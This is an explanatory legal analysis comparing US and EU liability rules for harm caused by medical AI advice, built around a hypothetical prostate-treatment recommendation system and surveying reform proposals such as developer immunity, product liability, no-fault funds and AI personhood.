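Hogan Lovells found in 2026 that no clear framework had emerged for claims against AI developers. The TruDi cases remain undecided, and the judge in *Garcia* only let a claim about a companion chatbot proceed. Martin Hilbert, a professor who studies algorithms in society, told Axios that courts around the country are concluding that AI companies are responsible for what their systems do, but that seems too strong for medicine.

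Winters's case could still affect doctors' software. If a court treats ChatGPT's health advice as the result of a design defect, the prostate patient could argue that a system built specifically to recommend treatment is an even clearer case. If the court treats the advice as expression, the system's developer will argue that its output, "surgery", is expression too. The patient could answer that the system calculated its recommendation from his medical record and a surgeon acted on it, which is very different from publishing an opinion.

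## How European law eases proof against an opaque product

In the United States, the prostate patient must persuade a court that the software is a product and then find a flaw in it. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the new Product Liability Directive, counts software as a product and makes a flaw easier to prove. It replaces a 1985 directive and applies to products that go on the market or into service after 8 December 2026. A correction in May 2026 made that date one day earlier. Older products stay under the 1985 rules. England also keeps those rules in substance, because it left the EU with a 1987 statute based on them.

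Each member state has to write the directive into its own law. With a few exceptions, its version cannot be stricter or more lenient than the directive.

### Who counts as the maker

Article 4 of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) defines software as a product. The directive's recitals, its explanatory paragraphs, add that this includes AI systems and software used through the cloud. Software is covered whether or not a regulator has classed it as a medical device, so a developer can't escape product liability by staying outside device regulation, as it might in the United States.

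Information is still not a product, and the recitals give e-books as an example. The developer could therefore repeat its American argument that the word "surgery" is only information. That argument would be harder to win in Europe, because legislators named AI systems among the software they meant to cover, and AI systems mostly produce information.

If the developer is outside the EU, the patient can also sue the company that imported the system or the developer's authorised representative in the EU. A hospital can also become a manufacturer if it builds its own system or substantially modifies a purchased one without the developer's involvement. Retraining the prostate system on local patients might count as a substantial modification if it changed the system's risks.

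### What the patient must prove

Article 10 requires the patient to prove that the system was defective, that he suffered damage and that the defect caused it. He doesn't have to prove that anyone at the company was careless.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that a person is entitled to expect. The court considers what the public at large is entitled to expect, not what the particular patient hoped for. It takes into account the product's design, instructions, reasonably foreseeable use and any ability to keep learning after sale. Foreseeable use includes some misuse, such as a machine operator's lapse of concentration. A court could reasonably include a busy doctor's overreliance on the system's advice, since automation bias is well known.

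Warnings protect the developer less than they do in the United States. They are part of the product's presentation, but under the recitals they can't make an otherwise defective product safe. The developer also can't reduce what it owes the patient because the doctor made mistakes or because a contract with the hospital puts all responsibility on clinicians.

### Court-ordered disclosure

Once the patient has sued and presented enough evidence to make his claim plausible, Article 9 entitles him to relevant evidence that the developer holds. He might meet that standard with his medical record and a urologist's opinion that surveillance would have suited him better. He could then ask for the system's test results, a description of its training data and any complaints from hospitals.

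The developer may have to compile new documents from what it already has, such as a table of accuracy by age group. The court can also order it to present complicated evidence in an understandable form. But disclosure must be necessary and proportionate, and a judge can protect trade secrets by redacting documents or limiting who sees them. The text does not clearly oblige the developer to run new experiments for the patient.

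The hospital may hold the best evidence, such as the exact inputs on the day of the recommendation. A patient who hasn't sued the hospital has to rely on national rules to get it, because the directive leaves disclosure by third parties to the member states. The directive also leaves disclosure before a lawsuit to national law.

### When a court presumes a defect or its effect

Under Article 10(2), a court must presume that the system was defective if:

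- the developer fails to disclose evidence as Article 9 requires
- the system breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury
- an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the injury

The last of these covers cases like an exploding glass bottle. It wouldn't help the prostate patient, because a recommendation of surgery looks sensible. Breach of a safety rule is more promising. Under the recitals, this includes failing to build in legally required logging, and breaching the AI Act's transparency duties might also qualify once they apply to medical devices.

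If the patient establishes a defect, and his injury is of a kind that typically results from it, the court must presume that the defect caused the injury.

Article 10(4) matters most for a black box because disclosure alone may not explain it. The court must presume a defect, causation or both if two conditions are met. Proof must remain excessively difficult despite disclosure, especially because of technical or scientific complexity, and the patient must show that the defect or causal link to be presumed is likely. The European Parliament and Council name machine learning and innovative medical devices as possible sources of such complexity. The patient has to argue that proof is excessively difficult, but he need not prove that difficulty or explain how the AI works.

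The claimant must still prove his injury in the ordinary way. The developer can dispute that proof is excessively difficult and rebut any of the presumptions.

The directive doesn't define "likely". In countries whose courts normally demand a high degree of probability, the presumption should really help claimants. In Ireland, where civil claimants already need to show only that something is more likely than not, it may add little unless judges read "likely" as less than that.

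### The claim of an 80-year-old man

Suppose the patient is 80, lives in the EU and was treated with a system that went on sale in 2027. As before, the system is right for 70% of men over 75, while doctors working alone are right for 85%, and the developer's own tests showed this.

Disclosure would probably reveal the accuracy figures. A court could then easily find a defect, since the public may expect software not to give confident advice to a group it serves worse than doctors do. The developer would have a better defence if it had told hospitals not to use the system for such men and programmed it to refuse.

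The patient gains most on causation. On the earlier figures, there may be only an even chance that a doctor working alone would have spared him surgery, which falls just short of what an American court requires. In the EU, he could argue that needless surgery is typical of this defect, so the court must presume causation. The developer would then have to show that the doctor would have operated anyway, and an even chance shouldn't be enough. The developer might reply that the presumption suits products that injure people directly, not advice that a doctor chose to follow. Under the recitals, courts should decide what harm is typical mainly from similar cases, and there are hardly any yet.

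| Step | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Is the software a product? | Courts disagree | Yes |
| Evidence from the developer | Discovery, after he has sued and alleged a defect | Disclosure, after he has sued and made the claim plausible |
| Evidence from a hospital he hasn't sued | He can subpoena it | Depends on national law |
| Proof of defect | Usually an expert and a reasonable alternative design | Less safety than the public may expect, which the court may presume |
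| Proof of causation | More likely than not | The court may presume it |
| Effect of the doctor's carelessness | May reduce the developer's share in many states | None on what the developer owes him |

American discovery can be more powerful because the patient's lawyer can question the developer's engineers under oath, which many European courts would not allow. But the patient's expert must satisfy the judge that his methods are reliable, a test that federal courts have applied since *Daubert* (1993) and many states have copied. An expert who suspected that a referral letter had influenced the system, but had no way to rerun it, might not be allowed to tell the jury. In Europe, the same suspicion, backed by other evidence, might be enough to show that a defect was likely.

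A patient in the EU also has more time to investigate. He has three years to sue from when he knew, or should have known, about the injury, the defect and who was liable. That would have eased the time pressure on Erin Ralph, the Texas claimant in the navigation system case. The right to sue under EU law normally expires ten years after the product went on the market, or after 25 years if the injury was slow to appear.

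### A wrong answer from a system that beats doctors

A man of 60 has a harder case. The system is right for 92% of men his age, compared with 85% for doctors. Its error in his case shouldn't be enough to make it defective, because the public can hardly be entitled to perfect advice when careful doctors are wrong more often. Every hospital also runs the same model, so a court that called it defective because of one error would in effect be calling it defective for the 92 in every 100 men it advises well, too.

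The presumption in Article 10(4) doesn't remove this problem. Suppose 200 of 1,000 treatment systems are defective, and 20% of the defective systems and 8% of the sound ones would give this man the wrong advice. That makes 40 defective systems and 64 sound ones. A court that knew only that a system had given him the wrong advice could put the chance that it was defective at 40 in 104, or about 38%, so he needs evidence of something besides the error.

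He might find it in the referral letter. Suppose the system makes eight errors in every 100 men his age, three of them because of phrases such as "for surgery", and the developer could have prevented those three without causing others. The system would still outperform doctors, but the public may reasonably expect it not to recommend an operation because of a stray phrase. A car with excellent brakes can still have a defective airbag. Judging each flaw separately seems better than excusing them all because the system performs well on average.

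If the developer later releases a version that ignores referral letters, the patient can't rely on that alone to prove the earlier version was defective. Under Article 7(3), a product isn't defective merely because a better product or an update appears.

### Defences, updates and continued learning

Under the development risk defence, the developer can escape liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The defence depends on the objective state of knowledge, not on what the developer knew. If an ordinary test would have shown that phrases in referral letters affected the advice, the defence fails even if the developer never ran the test.

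The defence might succeed if no one could have discovered the flaw. But the developer can't rely on opacity alone because, under the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product capable of unexpected behaviour is liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

Member states can depart from this defence. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), Finland will continue to exclude it, while Germany will keep it with an existing exception for genetic engineering. The same undiscoverable flaw could therefore lead to compensation in Finland but not in Germany.

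A manufacturer can also normally defend itself by proving that the defect probably arose after the product went on the market. A software developer often can't use this defence, because the product remains within its control as long as it can supply updates, and it is liable for defects due to its software, its updates or its failure to supply an update needed for safety. If the developer of the prostate system learns in 2028 that the system performs badly for older men and leaves it unchanged, a patient treated in 2029 can rely on the failure to update it.

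A major update can also count as a new product. The recitals treat a substantially modified product as reaching the market when the change happens, even if the change results from an AI system's continuous learning. A system sold in 2025 might therefore come under the new rules if the developer substantially changed it in 2027.

Other defences matter less here. The developer isn't liable if a legal requirement caused the defect, and a court can reduce the award if the patient was partly at fault. A court would have little reason to do so unless, for example, the patient had given his doctor false information.

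### Which countries are ready

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to pass their laws, and many will miss the deadline. By late summer, Reed Smith found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve more had drafts, while Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no publicly known progress.

The Bundestag, the German parliament, has since passed a bill to modernise product liability law. It did so in the week of 8 October (*Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, press release, 2026), the date announced for the vote (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*). The new rules start on 9 December (Nicolas, 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*). In Austria, consultation on a draft ended on 12 November, and on 4 December the government had still not sent a bill to parliament (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*).

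The delay matters because a patient normally can't rely directly on a directive against a private company. Courts in a country that misses the deadline must interpret existing national law to fit the directive as far as possible, but they may be unable to read a new presumption into that law.

National versions may also differ on proof. Finland and Sweden propose softer wording than "excessive difficulties", which could make the presumption easier to use. Reed Smith doubts whether the directive allows this, and courts may have to decide.

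### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The Product Liability Directive doesn't cover claims that a doctor used a product carelessly or that a hospital chose it badly. In September 2022, the European Commission made a separate proposal to help with claims based on fault. According to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, the proposal would have created a rebuttable presumption of causality and let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems suspected of causing damage. The claimant would still have had to establish fault.

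The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would drop the proposal, and formally did so that October. It said this was because it foresaw no agreement, according to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025). The announcement came just after the US vice president, JD Vance, had criticised European regulation of AI at a summit in Paris, but Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) notes that the proposal's prospects were already poor. IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025) reports that Commissioner Henna Virkkunen also argued that the directive would have led to different rules in different countries. This objection is odd, because without the directive each country keeps its own rules.

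Parliament was divided too. Its consumer protection committee called the proposal premature and unnecessary in May 2025. In December its legal affairs committee rejected a plan to challenge the withdrawal in court, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament’s Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action*.

ITPro's *The EU just shelved its AI liability directive* reports that industry figures hoped the directive's withdrawal would "clean up the patchwork of AI regulation", while critics called it a "strategic mistake". When the argument resumed in a parliamentary debate on 22 October 2026, Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member, compared AI to an exploding phone charger, whose manufacturer has to pay for the damage. Arba Kokalari, from the centre-right, replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over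 AI liability rules*).

The Product Liability Directive will make the manufacturer pay for the kind of harm a phone charger causes, so the charger is a poor example for the critics. Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, makes the stronger point that fines under the Act don't compensate victims, who still struggle to prove fault and causation (Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*). A study that Parliament published in July 2025 went further. It found that neither directive dealt adequately with high-risk AI and called for strict liability designed for such systems (Inside Privacy, *European Parliament study recommends strict liability regime for high risk AI systems*).

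The prostate patient probably lost little when the Commission withdrew its proposal. The Commission had explained in the recitals that the rules need not cover harm from a human decision where AI had only given advice, because the claimant could trace the harm to the person who decided. The patient's doctor made that kind of decision. The proposal would have been more useful to a patient whose hospital let software act without a doctor's approval.

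Claims based on fault therefore remain a matter for national law (Baker McKenzie, 2026). A patient who sues his doctor or the hospital must prove carelessness and causation under his own country's rules, without the new presumptions. If the system was defective, he may do better to sue the developer, which must compensate him in full even if the doctor was also careless.

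## Who pays now, and proposals to move responsibility

Europe's new directive will let many injured patients claim directly from the software developer, while American patients more often have to claim from the people who treated them. In the view of Brian Anderson, head of the Coalition for Health AI, health care providers in most US states are liable if something goes wrong while they are using an AI tool (Tanner, 2026, *The liability battle over medical AI is coming*).

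The prostate doctor would seldom pay the man herself. Her employer or malpractice insurer normally would, and might then try to recover some of the money from the developer. Who ends up paying therefore depends on contracts and insurance as well as on fault.

### What the hospital answers for

A hospital pays for the negligence of its employees, but many American doctors work in hospitals as independent contractors. A patient can often still sue the hospital if it presented the doctor as its own and the patient relied on that, for example in an emergency department where he saw whoever was on duty. The prostate patient would find it harder to sue the hospital if he chose his urologist himself and she only had permission to operate there.

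A hospital can also be liable for its own carelessness. In *Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital* (1965), a college football player broke his leg and the doctor on call put it in a plaster cast. The player's toes swelled and turned dark, and he eventually lost the leg below the knee. The Illinois Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the hospital. The jury could have found that the hospital should have had enough trained nurses to recognise the danger, or should have made the doctor consult a specialist.

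Pennsylvania's highest court listed four duties of this kind in *Thompson v. Nason Hospital* (1991). A hospital must keep its facilities and equipment safe and adequate, choose competent doctors, oversee everyone who practises medicine there, and enforce adequate rules. The patient must show that the hospital knew or should have known about the failing. Not every state recognises the claim in this form.

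Most of what a hospital does with an AI system falls under one of these duties. The hospital chooses the product, connects it to patient records, installs updates and decides whether doctors have to use it. Suppose the developer had disclosed in its documents that the system is right for only 70% of men over 75, and the hospital left it switched on for them. The man of 80 would have a good claim against the hospital even if his doctor had never seen the figure.

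His claim would be weaker if the hospital had to discover the figure itself. A hospital that treats 20 such men a year would expect the system to be wrong about six of them and its doctors alone to be wrong about three. Such a small difference could easily be chance, and it might take years to learn which men had the wrong treatment.

In England, whether the doctor or the hospital is liable matters less to most patients, because National Health Service hospitals pay for the negligence of the doctors they employ. They do so through a scheme that pools the risk across hospitals.

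If an American jury blames both the hospital and the developer, state law determines how much the patient can collect from each. Suppose the jury awards $1 million and finds the hospital 60% at fault and the developer 40%. Some states would let the patient collect the full amount from either one, while others would make each pay only its own share. If the developer has gone bankrupt, the patient could still collect $1 million from the hospital in the first group of states, but only $600,000 in the second.

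### How contracts move the bill

After paying the patient in full, the hospital could ordinarily ask the developer for its $400,000 share, but the software licence may prevent this. Developers commonly disclaim any promise that the product is accurate, and they may add that clinicians make all final decisions, as HeartWise did in the *Sampson* case. They also cap what the customer can recover. If the cap is one year's fee of $150,000, the hospital bears the other $850,000.

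An indemnity, a promise by one party to cover another's losses from certain claims, goes further. If the hospital has agreed to indemnify the developer against claims about patient care, the developer may end up paying nothing. The patient can still sue the developer because he never signed the licence, but the hospital would have to reimburse the developer for whatever it paid him.

The AMA objects to the indemnification clauses in vendors' contracts in its October 2026 framework on clinical AI liability, according to *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026).

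Hospitals can also ask developers to indemnify them. Mello calls the present a buyer's market and advises hospitals to bargain for an indemnity, a requirement that the developer carry adequate insurance, information for monitoring the tool, and an agreement that the disclaimers in the terms of use won't apply. The insurance matters because a small company may be unable to pay what it has promised. ArentFox Schiff's *AI Service Agreements in Health Care* advises that the indemnity should expressly cover claims about algorithmic bias. It also warns that vendors may resist broad terms, especially where they use data to improve their models for other customers.

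A large hospital group can bargain like this, but a practice with two doctors will probably have to accept the standard terms, even though it treats its patients using the same software.

Hospitals and the companies that build the most advanced general-purpose models are arguing over who will control AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves, and who will be responsible for them. "There's a standoff right now," Anderson told Tanner. Hospitals fear that an agent could act outside their protected systems and expose patients' records, and that clinicians won't know why an agent made a decision.

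Hospitals and developers both have reasonable arguments about who should monitor these models. A hospital can't inspect the model, and Bettelheim reports that hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor performance because flaws in a black box are hard to identify. But the hospital decides which records an agent can open and whether it can place an order without approval, and a company that sells the same model to thousands of customers can't easily supervise those choices. The device makers' association AdvaMed also wants the FDA to avoid monitoring duties that add burdens regardless of a product's risk.

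### What insurers cover

A malpractice policy normally covers claims about a doctor's professional services. A claim that she chose the wrong treatment falls under it whether she consulted a textbook or an AI system, so a policy that doesn't mention AI will usually protect her. But her insurer could add an AI exclusion when she renews. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. These apply to general liability policies, which cover accidents such as a visitor's fall, so they don't remove a doctor's malpractice cover, but they do show that some insurers would rather not carry the risk.

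Developers can also have gaps in their insurance. Policies that cover a technology company's professional mistakes often exclude bodily injuries like the prostate patient's. The company then needs separate product liability cover, but general US law doesn't require it to buy any.

Doctronic, a company testing AI-assisted prescription renewals in Utah, has obtained malpractice insurance. Anderson told Tanner this might be a sign that more technology companies will accept a share of liability, particularly for semi-autonomous uses. He added that Utah was considering shared liability.

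A prescription renewal is an easy case for an insurer, though. A doctor has already chosen the drug, the patient has taken it before, and Doctronic can refuse to renew risky medicines. The premium for a system that recommends cancer surgery would be much harder to set. A policy also pays only when the policyholder is legally liable. A patient who has to prove that the software was negligent gets no help with that from Doctronic's insurance, which only ensures that there is money to pay him if he wins.

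### Who could prevent the error most cheaply

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the law should place the cost of an accident on whoever could avoid it most cheaply. Similarly, according to Tanner, the AMA wants accountability to fall on the party best placed to understand a tool's risks and to prevent or reduce the harm.

The prostate system's weakness with older men can show who that is. The figures here are invented. In one year, doctors at 50 hospitals follow the system's advice for 1,000 men over 75. It is wrong about 300 of them. Doctors alone would have been wrong about 150, so the system adds 150 wrong treatments. At $100,000 each, they cause $15 million of harm.

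The doctors could send every man for a second opinion from someone who doesn't use the system, at $1,500 each. Each hospital could spend $60,000 checking several years of its own records, although the smallest would have too few older patients to see a pattern. The developer could sort its existing test results by age and stop the system from advising on men over 75.

| Who acts | Total cost | Wrong treatments prevented | Harm prevented | Cost per wrong treatment prevented |
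|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | $1.5 million | 90 | $9 million | $16,667 |
| Hospitals | $3 million | 120 | $12 million | $25,000 |
| Developer | $300,000 | 150 | $15 million | $2,000 |

In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution with the probability of an accident multiplied by the loss it would cause. By that measure, any of these precautions is worth taking if nobody else acts. But the developer's precaution is the least burdensome and the most effective, and once the developer has taken it, the others prevent no further harm from this flaw.

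The developer has a financial reason to act only if it expects to pay at least $300,000 in damages. That would take successful claims of $100,000 each from three of the 150 men, or 2%. Even that many may not succeed, because the men the system serves worst are among the least likely to sue. Each man had an ordinary operation or ordinary monitoring, so few of them would suspect the software. Mello says one obstacle to compensation is whether a patient's characteristics make his case attractive to a lawyer. American lawyers usually take a share of the award instead of a fee, and a retired man of 80 has no lost wages to claim. An expert able to examine the software could cost more than the lawyer's share.

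Other errors are cheapest for a different party to prevent. If one hospital's computers fail to send biopsy reports to the system, the hospital can repair the connection for far less than the developer would spend redesigning the product. If someone has typed the wrong tumour size, the doctor can compare it with the radiologist's report. Suppose this check takes $10 of her time, one record in 200 has a serious mistake, half of those mistakes would lead to a wrong treatment, and each wrong treatment does $100,000 of harm. The expected harm is $250 per patient, so she should check. A rule that makes one party pay for every error will therefore make it pay for some that another party could have prevented more cheaply.

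### What each proposal would change

This table compares present US law with the main proposals. The last column is about the system's weakness with men over 75.

| Rule | Who pays | What the patient must prove | If nobody can find the fault | Does the age flaw cost the developer money? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present US law | Usually the doctor or hospital | Carelessness, or a defective product | He usually gets nothing | Only if enough men sue and prove it |
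| Shield for doctors | Developer, or whoever required the tool | Depends on the statute | Probably nothing | More often than now, if patients can win against it |
| Immunity for developers who disclose (RISE Act) | Doctor or hospital | Carelessness by them | He usually gets nothing | Not once it has disclosed the flaw |
| Product liability for developers (AI LEAD Act) | Mainly the developer | A defect that injured him | He usually gets nothing | Yes, if enough men sue |
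| Joint liability | Developer, hospital and doctor together | That their joint work injured him | The group pays, if liability is strict | Yes, a share |
| No-fault compensation | A fund | An injury of a kind it covers | The fund pays | Only if its contributions reflect its record |
| Liability that rises with autonomy | Doctor for advice, developer for a system acting alone | Less as autonomy rises | The developer pays only at high autonomy | Little, while a doctor decides |
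| Legal personhood for AI | The AI's own insurance | Depends on how the law defines an AI's fault | Depends on the same definition | Only through premiums |

### A shield for doctors who use AI as intended

The AMA's framework, issued on 29 October 2026, assigns distinct responsibilities to physicians, developers and the organisations that deploy AI (Muoio, 2026, *Who’s responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?*). The AMA argues that physicians should not be expected to stand between the software and the patient, because much of AI's development and deployment is outside their control (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*).

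Two weeks later, Bettelheim reports, the AMA adopted a more ambitious position, calling for federal and state laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. The AMA also wants laws that require AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limits and performance data. It says a hospital, insurer or technology vendor that requires doctors to use a particular product should be responsible for harmful errors that result. These are requests to legislators, so they don't protect any doctor yet.

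In one of the AMA's examples, software makes a plausible treatment recommendation based on incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis, and the doctor may be unable to verify the inputs. The example is fair if the software hides its inputs. But if the doctor can open the record and see that a result is missing, she can prevent the error more easily than anyone else, and shielding her from liability would remove one of her reasons to look.

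The phrase "as intended" would decide many cases. If the developer claimed the Cures Act exemption, a doctor who simply follows the prostate system isn't using it as intended, so she could lose the shield just when she needs it. A developer could also write instructions that hardly any busy doctor would follow. The statute would need to define intended use by what the developer encourages in practice, including through its advertising and screen design.

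Another difficulty is that AMA policy requires AI tools to work within a physician-led team, at the direction of the treating physician, according to the Texas Medical Association's *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert*. A patient could argue that someone who insists on directing the tool should answer for the result. At an AMA panel covered by Medical Economics, one speaker said that physicians using AI should understand they are "ultimately responsible for patient outcomes" and called for mandatory transparency from developers.

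The AMA can fairly reply that directing a patient's care is different from controlling how software works. Liability can't make a doctor catch an error that nobody in her position could see, but ordinary negligence law should already protect a doctor who makes sensible checks. A shield limited to such doctors would mainly spare them the cost of a lawsuit and the risk of a harsh jury. A broader shield would also protect some careless doctors.

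The patient's position depends on what replaces his claim against the doctor. Suppose the man of 60 can't prove a defect in the software, which outperforms doctors on patients his age. If his doctor followed it without looking at his biopsy, he can sue her under present law. A liability shield that covered her would leave him with no one to sue. Legislators could avoid this by granting the shield only where patients have an easier claim against the developer, such as one with Europe's presumptions. Compulsory insurance alone wouldn't be enough, because the insurer pays only if the developer is liable.

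### Immunity for developers who disclose

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act in June 2025. The bill would protect AI developers from civil lawsuits over errors that occur when a doctor, lawyer or other "learned professional" uses their product to serve a client. To qualify, a developer would have to publish a model card and a specification of how it intends the model to behave, document the product's known limitations and failure modes, and keep all this up to date. The developer could withhold trade secrets unrelated to safety. The bill would not protect reckless or deliberate misconduct.

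The bill resembles the learned intermediary doctrine, but it would also block claims over the product's design, unless the developer had been reckless or worse.

In return, doctors would get information they now often lack. This could change who can prevent harm most cheaply. A hospital that learns of the 70% figure might need only $2,000 of staff time to switch the system off for men over 75. Across 50 hospitals that is $100,000, compared with $3 million if each has to search its own records. A doctor could use the figure too.

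A developer has to disclose only the weaknesses it knows about. If it has never broken down its results by age, it has no known age-related weakness to report, and immunity would give it less reason to look for one. Congress could partly fix this by requiring developers to test for foreseeable problems and publish the results. Even without that requirement, a hospital could refuse to buy a system whose model card has no figures for older men.

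Neither answer helps with a flaw that disclosure can't reveal in advance. Under the bill, if a phrase in a referral letter swayed the system and the developer had honestly documented everything it knew, the man couldn't sue the developer. His careful doctor would have a good defence too, so he would bear the loss, even if a court would otherwise have found that ordinary testing should have exposed the flaw.

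The RISE Act has not become law. If the current Congress hasn't passed it by the time it ends on 3 January 2027, the bill will lapse and would have to be reintroduced.

### Product liability for AI developers

The AI LEAD Act would instead move responsibility toward developers. Senators Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced it in September 2025. The bill would classify AI systems as products and let people sue developers in federal court for harm from a defective design, inadequate warnings or a broken promise about the product. Federal and state attorneys general could sue too. A hospital that substantially modified a system, or deliberately misused it, could be liable as well.

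For the prostate patient, this would settle the argument over whether software is a product. It might also help him sue over a device with premarket approval, because the rule that blocked the claim in *Riegel* applies to requirements imposed by states. Courts would have to decide whether a claim under a new federal statute avoids that rule.

The bill would also stop developers from using their contracts to waive customers' rights or unreasonably limit their own liability. The hospital whose contract caps the developer's liability at $150,000 could ask a court to strike down the cap. If the court agreed, the hospital could recover from the developer more of what it paid the patient, even if the patient never sued the developer.

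A developer that faces $15 million in claims over the prostate system can avoid most of them by spending $300,000 to exclude older men. Men of 60 would then keep getting advice that is better than their doctors'. This option weakens the common complaint that such laws may lead developers to withdraw useful products.

A more serious weakness for the patient is that he would generally still need to prove a flaw and a safer design, without the help of presumptions like Europe's. The bill's supporters can answer that a clear right to sue would give him access to the developer's documents, and that lawyers would invest more in these cases once they knew software counted as a product. That should help him prove the age flaw, which appears in the developer's own test results, but it would help less if nobody could explain why the recommendation was wrong.

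The bill has not become law either, and faces the same deadline in January.

### Joint liability for developer, hospital and clinician

Courts sometimes treat several connected companies as a common enterprise, so that each is liable for what the others did. David Vladeck, a law professor, suggested in 2014 that this could work for self-driving cars when nobody can tell which company caused a crash. Sullivan and Schweikart consider the same idea for medical AI.

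The man with prostate cancer would sue the doctor, the hospital and the developer as a group. He would not have to show whether the mistake came from the training data, the hospital's computers or the doctor's judgement. After paying him, they would divide the cost among themselves, by contract or in a second lawsuit. They know far more than he does about what happened, so it makes sense to leave that dispute to them.

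The man of 60 might still have to prove that someone in the group did something wrong. If so, joint liability helps when a patient can't say who was at fault, but not when nobody can say whether anyone was. Covering that case too would require strict liability, and the group would then pay him even though the system is more accurate than doctors and his own doctor was careful.

Doctors and hospitals could fairly object that they would be paying for a product they can't inspect. Sharing the cost also weakens everyone's reason to prevent the harm. Suppose doctors, hospitals and the developer each pay a third of the $15 million in harm caused by the age flaw. The developer's share is $5 million, so it would still spend $300,000 on the repair. But if the repair cost $8 million, the developer would lose money by making it, even though the repair would prevent $15 million in harm.

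Letting the group divide the cost by fault would reduce this problem, as would leaving individual doctors out. In 1994, two American law professors, Kenneth Abraham and Paul Weiler, argued for making hospitals liable for malpractice instead of their doctors. A hospital can buy better software, change its rules and negotiate with a developer, but a single urologist can't. She would still answer to her employer and the medical board.

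Courts developed the common enterprise rule for companies that shared owners, offices or money. A hospital that buys software from a developer is just a customer, so a legislature would probably have to create this kind of liability for hospitals and developers.

### No-fault compensation

A no-fault scheme pays injured people from a fund without requiring proof that anyone was careless. Holm, Stanton and Bartlett argued in 2021 that medical AI strengthens the case for such schemes in health care, because it makes fault harder to establish.

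Two existing schemes show how this might work. Congress created a fund for vaccine injuries in 1986, after lawsuits had begun to drive manufacturers out of the market. The money comes from a tax on each vaccine dose of 75 cents for every disease it protects against. People must generally claim from the fund before they can sue a manufacturer. New Zealand's scheme covers injuries from medical treatment in general, and in exchange patients lose the right to sue for compensation in most cases.

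The prostate patient would have to show that the fund covers his injury, though he would not have to explain the AI. That could be hard, because his surgeon operated well and incontinence and impotence are known effects of the operation. New Zealand excludes injuries that are an ordinary consequence of treatment. To compensate him, a fund for AI injuries would need to cover treatment that was wrong for the patient even though it went as planned, and somebody would then have to decide whether surveillance would have suited him better.

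Cost is another problem. Vaccines seldom cause serious injury, so a small tax is enough to fund compensation. The prostate system is wrong about one man in ten, so a fund that paid $100,000 for each error would need $10,000 for every recommendation. The fund would have to pay much less, cover only severe injuries, or exclude errors that doctors would also have made, although in most cases nobody knows what a doctor would have done.

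Critics also worry that developers would take less care if a fund paid for their mistakes. A fund could address this by charging each developer according to its record, as insurers do. The prostate system's developer would pay more if older men kept claiming, and the fund might notice the pattern before any hospital did, because it would receive claims from all 50 hospitals. That depends on patients realising they have a claim, so a notice that their doctor used AI would be more useful under this system than it is now.

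### Liability that rises with autonomy

Yavar Bathaee proposed a sliding scale of liability in 2018. When AI is only one part of a person's decision, ordinary negligence rules would apply. As the system acts more independently, liability would depend on how transparent it is, what limits its creators and users placed on it, and how closely they supervised it. An injured person would have the easiest claim when the system was opaque and had little supervision.

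Some companies already accept something like this when their software does a doctor's work. The developer of IDx-DR, which the FDA authorised in 2018 to detect diabetic eye disease without a doctor reading the images, has carried malpractice insurance for its system. Doctronic has a similar insurance policy in Utah.

The prostate system would be near the bottom of the scale, because a doctor makes the final decision. But if she always follows the system when they disagree, her approval changes nothing. A developer could exploit this by calling its product an assistant while telling hospitals that it outperforms their doctors. A court could look at how doctors use the system rather than what the developer calls it. If hospital records show that doctors gave way in 99 of 100 disagreements, the system was close to autonomous.

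This also has a drawback, because the developer's liability would depend on how its customers behave, and two hospitals with the same software might get different results. A better test might be whether the doctor had a real chance to catch the error. Mello includes the opportunity to catch a mistake in a risk assessment for AI tools, and says it depends partly on time pressure and how tightly the tool is tied to the next step. The prostate doctor had plenty of time, but she had no chance of catching an error that left no trace in the record or on her screen, so the developer should bear more of the responsibility for it. She should answer for missing a wrong tumour size, which she had a good chance of catching.

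This version of the scale assigns more liability to the developer when the AI's advice is opaque, even if a human signs the order. It comes closer than the other proposals to placing liability for each error on whoever could most easily have prevented it. But every case would involve a dispute about what the doctor could have seen, and the patient may need an expert to win it.

### Legal personhood for AI

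One proposal is to make an AI system a legal person, so that a patient could sue it directly. The system would need money to pay damages, so its developer or users would have to buy insurance for it. Sullivan and Schweikart consider this among several possible reforms.

In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider giving the most sophisticated robots the status of "electronic persons". More than 150 experts signed an open letter against the idea. By 2020 Parliament had concluded that AI systems did not need legal personality.

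Some mock jurors wanted to put part of the blame on the AI itself. Legal personhood would let juries do that by allowing the AI to be a defendant, and its insurer would pay its share.

But the patient would still have to show what the AI system did wrong. If a court compared it with a reasonable doctor, claims against a system that outperforms doctors would often fail. Comparing it with the best available software would make more claims succeed, but would penalise every system except the best one.

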